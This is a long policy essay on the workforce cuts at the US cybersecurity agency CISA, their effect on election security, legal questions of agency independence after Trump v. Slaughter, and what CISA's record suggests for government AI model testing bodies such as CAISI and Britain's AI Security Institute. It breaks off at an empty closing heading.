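By November 2025, when several states held elections, CISA had abandoned the situation room it used on election day to share news of bomb threats and cyberattacks with state and local officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reported that Steve Simon, Minnesota's Democratic secretary of state, told reporters his office did not know "whether we can rely on CISA" in 2026.

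In April, Michigan's deputy secretary of state, Aghogho Edevbie, told a hearing organised by House Democrats that the withdrawal of federal election support had "been very damaging". He said CISA employees used to work alongside his staff and travel to polling places, according to Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026). Those employees would have known the county officials and the buildings before anything went wrong.

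The administration then changed course. Landers and Adams report in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* that in August CISA held one of its first broad calls with state officials about the midterms. On 24 September CISA published an election security plan that Mullin had promised by mid-August. The plan listed the services CISA would offer and warned of hacked registration databases, dishonest insiders and bomb threats. Mullin said that CISA would carry it out "in full".

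The plan appeared 40 days before the election. Federal law generally requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before, so voting had effectively begun. A county that learned of a serious flaw in late September would have had to decide whether fixing it during an election was riskier than leaving it alone. One official said of the timing, "yeah, nice effort", according to Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). The plan was probably more useful for polling-place security, since arranging a police patrol takes less time than repairing software.

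Some states still wanted the help. Arizona planned to accept it on election day despite its complaints (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). But CISA did not return to its earlier role. In 2024 it had run a physical and digital "war room" with state and local officials and briefed reporters every few hours. The day before the 3 November 2026 vote, the New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*).

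The clearest loss is that officials went into the election with fewer ways to find out whether a problem in one county was also happening elsewhere. That does little harm in most elections, because most problems are local, but it would matter a great deal if someone attacked many offices at once. Democrats won control of the Senate, but that result doesn't show how well officials protected the voting systems. An undisturbed election would not show that CISA's help had been unnecessary either, because attackers may not have tried or the states' private contractors may have stopped them.

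### Officials who no longer trust CISA

When DHS made elections part of critical infrastructure, Matt Crane, then a Republican county clerk in Colorado, worried that the department would go too far. According to Votebeat (2026), Krebs and his colleagues won him over by setting limits on their own role, which Crane called "clear lines in the sand". He later worked for CISA as a contractor, helping counties use its services.

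Crane now runs the association of Colorado's county clerks. When NPR asked in 2026 about sharing security information with the federal government, he said, "I'm actively discouraging it." Local officials across the political spectrum told NPR that they were withholding voter data or security information because they feared the government could use it against them. They were also concerned because Mullin, who now leads CISA's parent department, had voted in Congress against certifying the 2020 result.

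Some of the distrust stems from the administration's handling of sensitive material that state officials had given to CISA. While reviving debunked theories about the 2020 election, the administration declassified records that included this material. *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections*, a ProPublica investigation (Mannix and Clark, 2026), reports that officials in some states now distrust the administration too much to confide in CISA. Before telling CISA about an unrepaired flaw, a state needs to trust that the description won't later be used in a political argument.

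Mannix and Clark also reported that, a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and report what it found so that they could give the findings to the White House. The reporters cited two former administration officials who knew of the request. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency*, which reprints the investigation, says the appointees also directed CISA not to tell the manufacturer about any flaws.

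The instruction to keep the manufacturer uninformed is much harder to defend than the test itself. Testing a voting machine is ordinary security work, and a White House that believed the machines were unsafe might want a test that the manufacturer could not influence. But CISA normally reports flaws to the manufacturer so that they can be fixed. If CISA had found a way to change votes and told only the White House, every county using that machine would have remained exposed.

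One of the former officials thought the White House could keep the findings "in their back pocket" and use them to reject election results it disliked. This was the official's inference about motive, and neither official is named. The request alarmed CISA's employees, who feared that the appointees were drawing them into political interference. Raw Story's *Horror as Trump aides’ ‘mind boggling’ secret voting machine hack request revealed* (2026) reports that White House spokesperson Lauren Bis, asked about the investigation, replied that Trump had "done more than any other President" for free and fair elections. Her reply did not explain why the manufacturer should not have known.

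CISA never carried out the request, which many county clerks would have considered an abuse. Its employees repeatedly told the appointees that it was impossible, partly because the government had just laid off the people who could have done the work, and the appointees eventually gave up. The same cuts had also left CISA unable to help county clerks.

A weak agency and a distrusted one therefore need different remedies. Congress can pay for more penetration testers if CISA has too few, but more testers will make clerks more cautious if they fear what the testers will do with the findings. To trust the agency, clerks would need restrictions they could rely on, such as a law against releasing the information or using it for any other purpose, and probably several elections in which nobody broke those restrictions. CISA and its predecessor took about three years to overcome the states' first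 suspicions, when the worst that most officials feared was federal meddling, and officials now have to consider whether the agency's superiors want to overturn their election results.

Another ProPublica investigation found the same fear inside DHS. David Harvilicz, an appointee there, had founded a company with a man involved in attempts to seize voting machines after the 2020 election. A current DHS official said it would be "super easy" for appointees to get hold of machines if they disliked the midterm results. Neither the business connection nor the official's remark is evidence of a plan. But a state official deciding whether to send CISA a diagram of the election network has to consider what appointees could do, because the state can't take the diagram back once CISA has it.

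Arizona's willingness to accept help shows that the distrust is not universal, and some of the criticism of CISA is exaggerated. Ryan Macias, an election security expert and former CISA consultant, told ProPublica that the agency was "literally nonexistent" in election preparation from 2025 to mid-September 2026, according to Talking Points Memo. The August call with state officials shows that this was not quite true, although the agency may have seemed absent to officials who had gone eighteen months without a regular contact.

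### What a study of the damage would need

No published study isolates the effect of the cuts on successful attacks. In August 2026, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to protect infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). GAO confirmed receiving the request and said it was deciding whether and when to do the study.

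Comparing the number of attacks CISA knew about before and after the cuts would be misleading. Suppose serious attacks on operators rose from 1,000 a year to 1,200, while the share CISA heard about fell from 10 percent to 7 percent because it had fewer people for victims to call. CISA's count would drop from 100 to 84, and the country would look safer. The compulsory reports due under CIRCIA would eventually reduce this problem, but they will begin after the cuts, so there will be no earlier reports to compare them with.

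Attackers have also changed. Greig reported that federal agencies warned in August 2026 of an "active threat" from people using AI-generated scripts to break into critical infrastructure. A rise in attacks after 2025 could be due to these tools, CISA's weakness or both. To tell these causes apart, GAO would need a comparison group of operators that faced the same attackers but kept CISA's help.

The resignations may have accidentally created a comparison group. Some regions probably lost most of their field advisers while others kept theirs, for reasons that had little to do with local security. Suppose operators in the regions that lost advisers took an average of 30 days to repair a serious flaw in 2024 and 45 days in 2026, while the average in the other regions rose from 30 days to 38. The estimated effect of losing the advisers would be (45 − 30) − (38 − 30), or seven days. Economists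 call this method difference-in-differences. It is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which GAO could check by seeing whether their repair times moved together before 2025.

GAO would need to know which operators used each service, when they lost it and whether they paid for a replacement. CISA should have most of the records on its own services, and GAO has a legal right to ask for them. Data on the results should come from outside CISA, such as from insurance claims or a company that scans the internet, so that CISA's decline doesn't affect the quality of the data.

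Repair times would be more informative than attack counts, because serious attacks on any one group are rare. If 2,000 small utilities lost their adviser and 1 percent of them normally suffered a serious attack each year, GAO would expect 20 attacks. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29, so if losing the advisers raised the true rate to 25 a year, a single year's count probably wouldn't reveal it. Attacks that come in waves, as in Minnesota, make the count even less reliable.

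For elections, GAO could compare how many incidents officials reported to CISA in 2024 and 2026, and ask a sample of clerks what they chose not to report and why. Clerks who no longer trust the federal government may not tell GAO either, so the survey would probably work better if the clerks' own associations ran it and kept respondents' names confidential.

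## Would regulatory power or legal independence have protected CISA?

Regulatory power would probably have slowed the cuts to CISA without preventing them. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss almost 90% of the staff of one powerful regulator, and only a lawsuit delayed the dismissals. Legal independence usually means that the president cannot dismiss an agency's head without a good reason. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out that protection for agencies with CISA's powers. Congress has other ways to protect an agency, though several have already worked less well than hoped elsewhere in the government.

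### Why a helper might be cheap to cut

If a president dismissed half the people who review new medicines at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug companies would complain to Congress within days, because they pay fees for those reviews and can't sell a new drug without one. Some could also sue, because the law requires the FDA to decide on their applications. If CISA lost half its penetration testers, a village water utility would wait longer for a free test that it can operate without. The utility has no legal right to the test, and there is no deadline for a court to enforce.

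This suggests a hypothesis about CISA. If a president dislikes two agencies equally, the one that only offers help should lose more of its staff than the one that regulates, because fewer people can block the cut or would be affected by it immediately. The hypothesis concerns how easily an administration can cut an agency, not why it would want to.

Some of the administration's choices fit the idea that regulatory power or legal independence protects an agency. When the health department announced in March 2025 that the FDA would lose about 3,500 posts, it exempted the staff who review drugs and medical devices. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and outside experts who investigated major hacks, existed only by executive order. DHS dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

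The pattern also appears within CISA. The October 2025 layoff notices went to staff in its Stakeholder Engagement and Infrastructure Divisions, which work with outside partners, according to a letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office. In the 2027 budget, the White House aimed its cuts at election security, misinformation and "external engagement" (SiliconANGLE, *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut*, 2026), but asked for more money to monitor federal networks, where CISA can give orders. This fits the hypothesis, but an administration that simply thought federal networks mattered more would do the same.

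### Other reasons for the cuts

The most obvious alternative explanation is Trump's anger about the 2020 election. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, feared that the administration was punishing CISA's employees for their work on that election (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts*, 2026). Trump's 2025 memorandum about Krebs supports this view. If Trump's anger were the whole explanation, CISA's powers would have made little difference, and the danger would pass when he left office.

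Other Republicans had turned against CISA before Trump returned to office. In September 2023, more than 100 House Republicans voted to cut its budget by a quarter. In June 2024, Rand Paul said he would "like to eliminate" the agency, in an interview quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He cited the First Amendment. By moving into policing false claims, CISA therefore made enemies who might have outlasted Trump, though that work was too small to explain the size of the cuts.

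The administration was also shrinking most of the government. Federal civilian employment fell by roughly a tenth in 2025. At that rate CISA would have lost about 340 people, 31 percent of the 1,110 it actually lost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), another part of DHS that Trump had criticised, shrank from about 25,800 employees to 22,100, according to a draft resolution from Rep. Bell's office (2026). At CISA, the same 14 percent fall would have meant losing about 490 people. The dates don't match exactly, but on either comparison more than half of CISA's loss needs another explanation.

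CISA was vulnerable partly because it is inside DHS. The department wanted staff for immigration enforcement and could transfer them from CISA, and a dispute in Congress over immigration shut down CISA along with the rest of the department. A regulator inside DHS would have faced the same transfers and missed pay.

These explanations can all be true. Trump's grievance and the speech disputes gave the administration a motive to act against CISA, while the agency's weak legal position and its parent department gave the administration the means. More regulatory power would have changed the means but left the motive in place.

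### Three theories of how agencies survive

The political scientist David Lewis catalogued the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and recorded how far Congress had insulated each from the president. An agency is more insulated if it sits outside the cabinet departments, has a board instead of a single head, or has leaders with fixed terms. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he argued that Congress insulates agencies mainly when its majority distrusts the president. In related articles, he found that 62 percent of the agencies had since been abolished, and that insulated ones tended to last longer.

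CISA has almost none of these protections, and Lewis's theory explains why. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in 2018, and nobody in Congress objected to the bill creating CISA. The theory also predicts that CISA would be fragile, but Lewis counted only agencies that were abolished, and CISA still exists. His data would not show an agency that survived but lost a third of its staff.

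Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), argued that an agency's design results from a fight between its supporters and opponents. Supporters know they will lose power one day, so they write detailed rules to bind whoever comes next. Opponents bargain for features that will make the agency work badly. Other departments' allies bargained over the CISA bill, as Moe would expect, but its supporters hardly tried to bind anyone. They had little reason to, because the bill had no organised opponents and the president who later cut CISA was the one who signed it.

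Moe also thought that rules of this kind, which stop an opponent from wrecking an agency, also stop its own managers from running it well. That would be a serious problem at CISA, whose staff may have a few hours to warn a hospital about ransomware.

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter examined how agencies gain independence by means other than law. He found that officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture around 1900 won freedom of action by building a reputation for doing something nobody else could, and by building support among groups that had little else in common. Politicians then found it politically difficult to refuse them. On this theory, CISA's support among companies and state officials of both parties should have protected it, and its loss of Republican trust should have weakened that protection.

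Carpenter's account fits Congress's behaviour fairly well. Appropriators refused much of the cut Trump wanted, and by July 2026 Republicans were trying to save CISA, according to a Politico report summarised in Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026). But most of the employees had left by then, without a vote in Congress. Reputation protected CISA's budget better than its workforce, which the president controlled. Lewis's forms of insulation, by contrast, are meant to limit the president's control.

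### A bank regulator, a safety commission and a British cousin

| Agency | Legal form | Funding | What happened from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | One director inside DHS, few powers over companies | Yearly appropriations | Lost a third of its staff |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | One director, broad powers over lenders | Federal Reserve earnings, up to a cap | Courts blocked the dismissal of about 88% of its staff; Congress cut the cap by almost half |
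| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Five members with seven-year terms, power to seek recalls | Yearly appropriations | Trump removed three Democratic members and proposed ending its separate existence |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Advisory, part of an intelligence agency | British intelligence budget | Kept its role while its parent's budget rose |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the hardest case for the hypothesis that regulatory power and independent funding deter cuts. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to police mortgages, credit cards and other loans. It can write rules and sue companies, and it draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. Yet in April 2025 its acting leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees.

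A federal judge stopped the dismissals within a day. The employees' union and several consumer groups had sued, arguing that about 200 people could not perform the duties Congress had given the bureau, such as answering consumers' complaints. An appeals panel sided with the government in August, but the full appeals court agreed in December to rehear the case, so the layoffs remained on hold at the end of 2025. The bureau's enforceable duties had delayed the layoffs by at least eight months. CISA's employees had a weaker legal argument, and most of those who left had accepted an offer to resign.

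The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's independent funding protected it less than its designers had hoped. Its director has to request the money from the Federal Reserve, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed none for the next quarter. In July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 percent of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. Independent funding protects an agency from neglect by Congress, but not from a head who declines the money or a hostile majority that rewrites the law.

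The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the agencies Moe had studied, can seek recalls of dangerous products and fine companies that hide hazards. The law allowed a president to remove its members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection CISA's director lacks. Trump removed the three Democrats anyway in May 2025. A judge reinstated them in June, and the Supreme Court let the removals take effect again in July. The White House also proposed moving the commission's work into the health department. The companies the commission regulates did not rush to defend it, and many companies would be glad to see their regulator shrink. This weakens the idea that a regulated industry will defend its regulator.

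Britain's National Cyber Security Centre looks much more like CISA. It opened in 2016, advises companies and helps victims of attacks, and has no power to fine anyone. It has no statute of its own because it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The government could reorganise it more easily than Trump could reorganise CISA. Yet the 2025 spending review gave Britain's intelligence agencies more money, and the centre reported handling 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before.

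A support agency with weak legal protection can therefore do well if nobody in power wants to hurt it. The centre had also avoided CISA's most politically dangerous work, tracking false claims online. A separate unit in another department did that, and free-speech campaigners directed their anger at that unit in 2023. Because nobody attacked the centre, its experience doesn't show how well it would have withstood an attack.

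### Why these cases cannot settle the cause

The four agencies differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate the hypothesis from its four rivals. Each of the five explanations can be put as a yes-or-no question: does the agency mostly help, does the president resent it, has it been drawn into disputes over speech, is its government cutting staff generally, and does it sit inside a department with other priorities? There are 32 possible combinations of answers, and four agencies can cover at most four of them. For CISA the answer to all five is yes, so its losses cannot show which factor mattered.

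The American cases aren't independent of each other either. The same president and budget director made decisions about all three. A different administration might have respected the commission's legal protections, or ignored CISA. A better test would compare several hundred federal agencies to see whether those with enforceable duties lost fewer staff than others that the administration disliked as much. It would need a measure of dislike that isn't based on the cuts.

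The bureau and the commission show that regulatory power does not guarantee an agency's safety, and the British centre shows that an agency can be safe without it. The bureau's case also offers some evidence that specific duties help an agency's defenders delay a cut once they reach a court.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but contains little about dismissing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could remove executive officers without the Senate's consent. President Franklin Roosevelt later dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because he wanted someone who shared his views, although the law protected commissioners from dismissal without cause. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt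 and made an exception for the FTC. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, so its members did not exercise the president's power.

Congress relied on that exception to create many agencies, usually led by several members with staggered terms and a limit on how many could come from one party. The Court later began to narrow the exception. Ballotpedia traces the change through *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), in which the Court ended protection from dismissal for officials who ran agencies alone. From 2020, Congress could not have been confident that such protection for CISA's single director would survive in court, and it would have needed to replace the director with a commission.

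Trump tested the remaining for-cause removal protections in March 2025, when he dismissed both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over such dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Slaughter won in the lower courts.

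The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on 29 June, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Court held that the president must be able to dismiss FTC members at will because the agency writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. It overruled any remaining part of *Humphrey's Executor* that conflicted with this. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the president "emerges with far greater power than ever before", as quoted in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies* (Schonfeld, 2026). The ruling affects about two dozen agencies run by boards or commissions.

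The majority did not decide whether Congress may protect the Federal Reserve or the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. In a separate ruling, the Court found that Trump had failed to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, answer the accusations against her before he dismissed her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Roberts accepted that some bodies exercise no executive power, and cited an earlier case that described powers of an "investigative and informative nature" as aids to Congress.

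That last category creates an awkward choice for anyone who wants to protect CISA, because the more power the agency has over companies, the clearer it is that the president must control its leadership. An agency that only studied attacks and published advice might qualify for independence, but CISA also issues subpoenas and orders other agencies to secure their networks. Congress could perhaps move the advisory work to a new body that answers to Congress, as GAO does. That body could not give orders, and intelligence agencies might be slower to share secrets with it.

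The president could also use any regulatory power CISA was given. When courts strike down a protection against dismissal, they usually leave the agency's other powers in place. If Congress had let CISA order counties to hand over voting machines for inspection, the political appointees who asked CISA to secretly hack a machine could have pressed the director to issue such an order. The president could then have replaced a director who refused. Some of the officials who want a stronger CISA would not want it if the president could use its powers this way.

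### A fixed term for the director

Members of Congress proposed a fixed term for CISA's director before Trump dismissed Krebs. According to ExecutiveGov's *Two House Bills Seek to Provide CISA Subpoena Authority, Steady Leadership*, a Katko bill to give the director a five-year term passed the House Homeland Security Committee in 2020, and its supporters wanted to protect the office from political whims. Another proposal, described by PubKGroup, would have allowed the director two five-year terms and made the assistant directors career officials.

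After the dismissal, members of both parties tried again. In 2021 Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to give the director a five-year term, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan House group introduces legislation to set term limit*. MeriTalk's *Reps Introduce Bill to Give CISA Director Five Year Term* lists Katko and Thompson, then the senior members of their parties on the committee, among his co-sponsors.

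A fixed term remains legal after *Slaughter*, but the president may end it early. Roberts pointed out that James Madison proposed this arrangement for a Treasury official in 1789. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. A fixed term would still have some value for CISA, because it would make it normal for a director to stay on under a new president. It would have made no difference since January 2025, because CISA has had no confirmed director in that time.

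Making the assistant directors career officials might help more, because they run the agency's daily work and the Court in *Slaughter* did not decide how far Congress may protect ordinary civil servants. A 2025 House bill, the *Protecting America's Cybersecurity Act*, would go further by reinstating dismissed staff and limiting future removals, but it would not have stopped employees from accepting offers to resign.

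### Leaving DHS

Moving CISA out of DHS would directly address the problem of competing priorities. The Secretary could no longer transfer its analysts to immigration work or hold up its contracts, and a dispute over the Border Patrol would not necessarily shut it down. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* that Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, wants to turn the department's main components into more independent standalone bodies. Rep. Moskowitz's office describes a bipartisan package that would take the Secret Service, FEMA and the Transportation Security Administration out of the department, but the summary in *Moskowitz Unveils Bipartisan Legislative Package to Reform the Department of Homeland Security* does not propose moving CISA.

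Some of CISA's critics want to move it too. *Department Of Homeland Security*, Ken Cuccinelli's chapter in the conservative plan Project 2025, recommended dismantling DHS and moving CISA to the Department of Transportation. Moving CISA would not necessarily strengthen it. At Transportation, it might have to compete with airports and highways for the secretary's attention.

Separating CISA from the Department of Homeland Security would also carry risks. The US Agency for International Development, which distributed foreign aid, was outside the cabinet departments, and the administration dismantled it within six months. A small independent agency has no cabinet secretary to argue for it in the White House, and CISA would need its own lawyers and personnel office. Separation would probably have prevented the transfers and perhaps the 76-day closure in 2026, but not the resignation offers, which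 went to employees across the government.

### A minimum written into law

Congress could instead set the number of people CISA must employ. The January 2026 spending agreement restricted cuts at FEMA, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). It also barred CISA from cutting so far that it "lacks sufficient staff" for its legal duties, in the text quoted by Briefly's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels*. The word "sufficient" makes this protection weak, because CISA's managers could say that 2,300 people were enough, and a judge would have no easy way to disagree.

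FEMA's experience suggests that a general legal protection might not keep CISA from losing staff. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from substantially reducing FEMA's ability to do its job, yet FEMA still lost a seventh of its staff. A minimum staffing level is clearer, but it can fail too. For several years Congress required the Border Patrol to keep at least 21,370 agents, but by September 2016 it had about 19,800 because it could not recruit fast enough. A minimum set today could also become wasteful as software takes over more of CISA's work.

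A bill from three House Democrats would order an assessment of the workforce CISA needs, like those the armed forces carry out (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). That would at least give Congress a staffing figure to defend that did not come from the White House.

A minimum level of service might work better than a minimum number of staff. Congress could require CISA to begin scanning an operator's systems within 30 days of a request. A utility that waited three months could then show that CISA had missed a legal deadline. Specific duties of this kind helped the employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in court. But managers would have an incentive to protect the scans at the expense of harder work that the law did not mention, such as hunting for intruders, so Congress would have to choose carefully which services to require.

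In April 2025, the contract for a list that gives each known software flaw a standard number came within a day of expiring. A lapse would have disrupted security teams around the world. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's responsibility for the list into law. Officials replied that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). That concern is reasonable for the technical details, but Congress could require that the list continue without saying how to run it.

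### A narrower mission

Many Republicans think CISA can best protect itself by doing less. Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that a disciplined CISA "earns bipartisan support in Congress and confidence from the industry", according to Utility Dive. This is close to Carpenter's theory. An agency widely trusted to fix computers loses some of that trust when it corrects political claims.

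The timing of the cuts weakens this advice, since the largest losses came after CISA had stopped working on false claims. Narrowing the mission did not spare the agency, though CISA might have made fewer enemies if it had stayed out of the speech disputes from the start.

CISA's mission could be narrowed in very different ways. A law that barred it from asking companies to remove lawful political speech would barely affect its security work and would give future critics less to fear. Ending its election work would remove help that many states had come to value. Dropping the field advisers would leave utilities with less help and would not settle any complaint about censorship. Congress would do best to write the ban on speech requests into law and leave the rest of the mission unchanged. Such a law would also have to overcome any objections from Paul, who wants tighter limits, and a possible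 presidential veto.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and experts expect them to examine CISA closely, according to *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller, 2026). But Trump can veto any reform they pass until January 2029. Conditions attached to spending and defence bills, which he needs to sign, have a better chance of becoming law than a new charter for the agency.

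### Whether an elected president should be able to redirect CISA

All of these protections make it harder for voters to change what an agency does. Trump had openly criticised CISA's election work before he won the 2024 election. If a president cannot redirect an agency he campaigned against, unelected officials are in effect overruling the voters. Roberts made this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that when an agency uses its power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also quoted Elena Kagan, one of the dissenting justices, who wrote as a law professor in 2001 that shielding officials from the president tends to increase Congress's power over them.

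Much of the objection is right. A new president should be able to choose CISA's director, stop the agency from talking to social media companies and have it spend more time on federal networks. Protection strong enough to prevent those changes would also have protected the mistakes CISA made in 2020. Officials who believe they are safe from elections may become careless about how their work looks to half the country.

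It is less convincing as a defence of how the administration made the cuts. Voters elect Congress too, and before Congress had voted on any cut, the administration emptied posts that Congress had funded. A president who wants a smaller agency can ask Congress for one, and the appropriators can agree or refuse in public.

Roberts's argument also assumes that voters can see the results. Millions of people would notice within a month if the government stopped sending pensions, but if CISA fails to warn a water utility, the utility's customers may never learn that a warning was possible and will probably blame the utility. If CISA had to publish how many requests for help it receives, how many it meets and how long they take, the president could still change the agency's priorities, and voters could judge the change.

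## What does CISA's record imply for AI safety agencies?

Two small public bodies test advanced AI models with the developers' permission, much as CISA scans a water utility's computers with the utility's permission. They are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute, in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CISA's history suggests that CAISI could easily lose its staff or its purpose, and some of that has already happened. The history is less useful for deciding how a regulator should treat AI developers, who are few and rich and make the product that might cause the harm.

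### Two bodies that test by agreement

A developer may give government testers early access to a new model before releasing it. The testers try, for example, to get the model to break into computers or explain how to make a biological virus more dangerous, and they tell the company what they found. The company then decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it as planned. Neither CAISI nor the British institute can forbid a release.

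The Commerce Department set up CAISI in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its current name in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to be the industry's main contact in government.

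CAISI now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump wants people to call AI "super intelligence". The campaign also extends beyond the Commerce Department. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 13 November 2026) describes how Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA, corrected a reporter's wording while flights were grounded across the country.

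CAISI has more serious problems than its new name. CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress began asking why in August. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

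Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make developers' testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but no such law has followed. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would work on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech.

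| | CISA | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2018 Act of Congress | Departmental decision | Departmental decision |
| Yearly budget | $2,605 million (2026) | $10 million | About £66 million (2025) |
| Access to private systems | Mostly by invitation | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Change in 2025 | Lost staff and its work on false claims | New name, "safety" dropped | New name, "safety" became "security" |

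At $200,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, put the appropriation at $15 million, which would still be small. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's according to figures from ABC News, and ten times according to those in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Neither body has a statute, so the difference must come from how much each government wants the work done.

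In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). CAISI apparently still had no statute in early December.

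### CISA's own part

CISA treats AI mainly as a source of cyberattacks and as another kind of software to defend. In January 2025 it published a voluntary playbook on how AI companies and operators could share information about attacks on AI systems. The division of labour with CAISI is fairly natural. If a new model is good at finding flaws in industrial controllers, CAISI might discover this before release, and CISA would have to warn the water utilities that own the controllers.

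That handover requires staff at both agencies. Trahan's office expected CAISI to work with CISA and several other agencies under a draft law that Trahan and Obernolte published in June 2026. Another bill would let DHS, CISA's parent department, order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would be the obvious part of DHS to advise on such an order, although it is short of staff.

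The FAQ names CISA only as a partner for CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that the office would have too little money and authority. CISA's record could raise the same concern, but the critique does not mention the agency. Neither work treats CISA as a precedent. The lessons in this section are therefore inferences from what happened to CISA and CAISI, and nobody has tested them on a larger set of agencies.

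### Where the comparison holds

CISA and CAISI both depend on access that companies can withdraw or limit. A utility can leave CISA's scanning service, and a developer can give CAISI two days with a model instead of two weeks. Shortened access is harder to notice than a withdrawal, because testers who run out of time may report that they found nothing alarming.

Both agencies also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. A CISA malware analyst could go to a bank, and a CAISI researcher could join one of the companies whose models CAISI tests. Such departures would hurt CAISI more. If ten people left a staff of 50, the agency might lose everyone who understood one kind of test. According to the LessWrong critique, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, was among those who left in the summer of 2026.

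The closest parallel between CISA and CAISI is that the executive controls both. The administration changed CAISI's name, purpose and leadership without a vote in Congress, just as it had emptied posts at CISA that Congress was still funding. No law makes CAISI independent, although ABC News describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Some people told ABC News that moving closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. They may be right about the money, but CAISI might then find it harder to publish a result that embarrassed a company the president liked.

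### Where it breaks down

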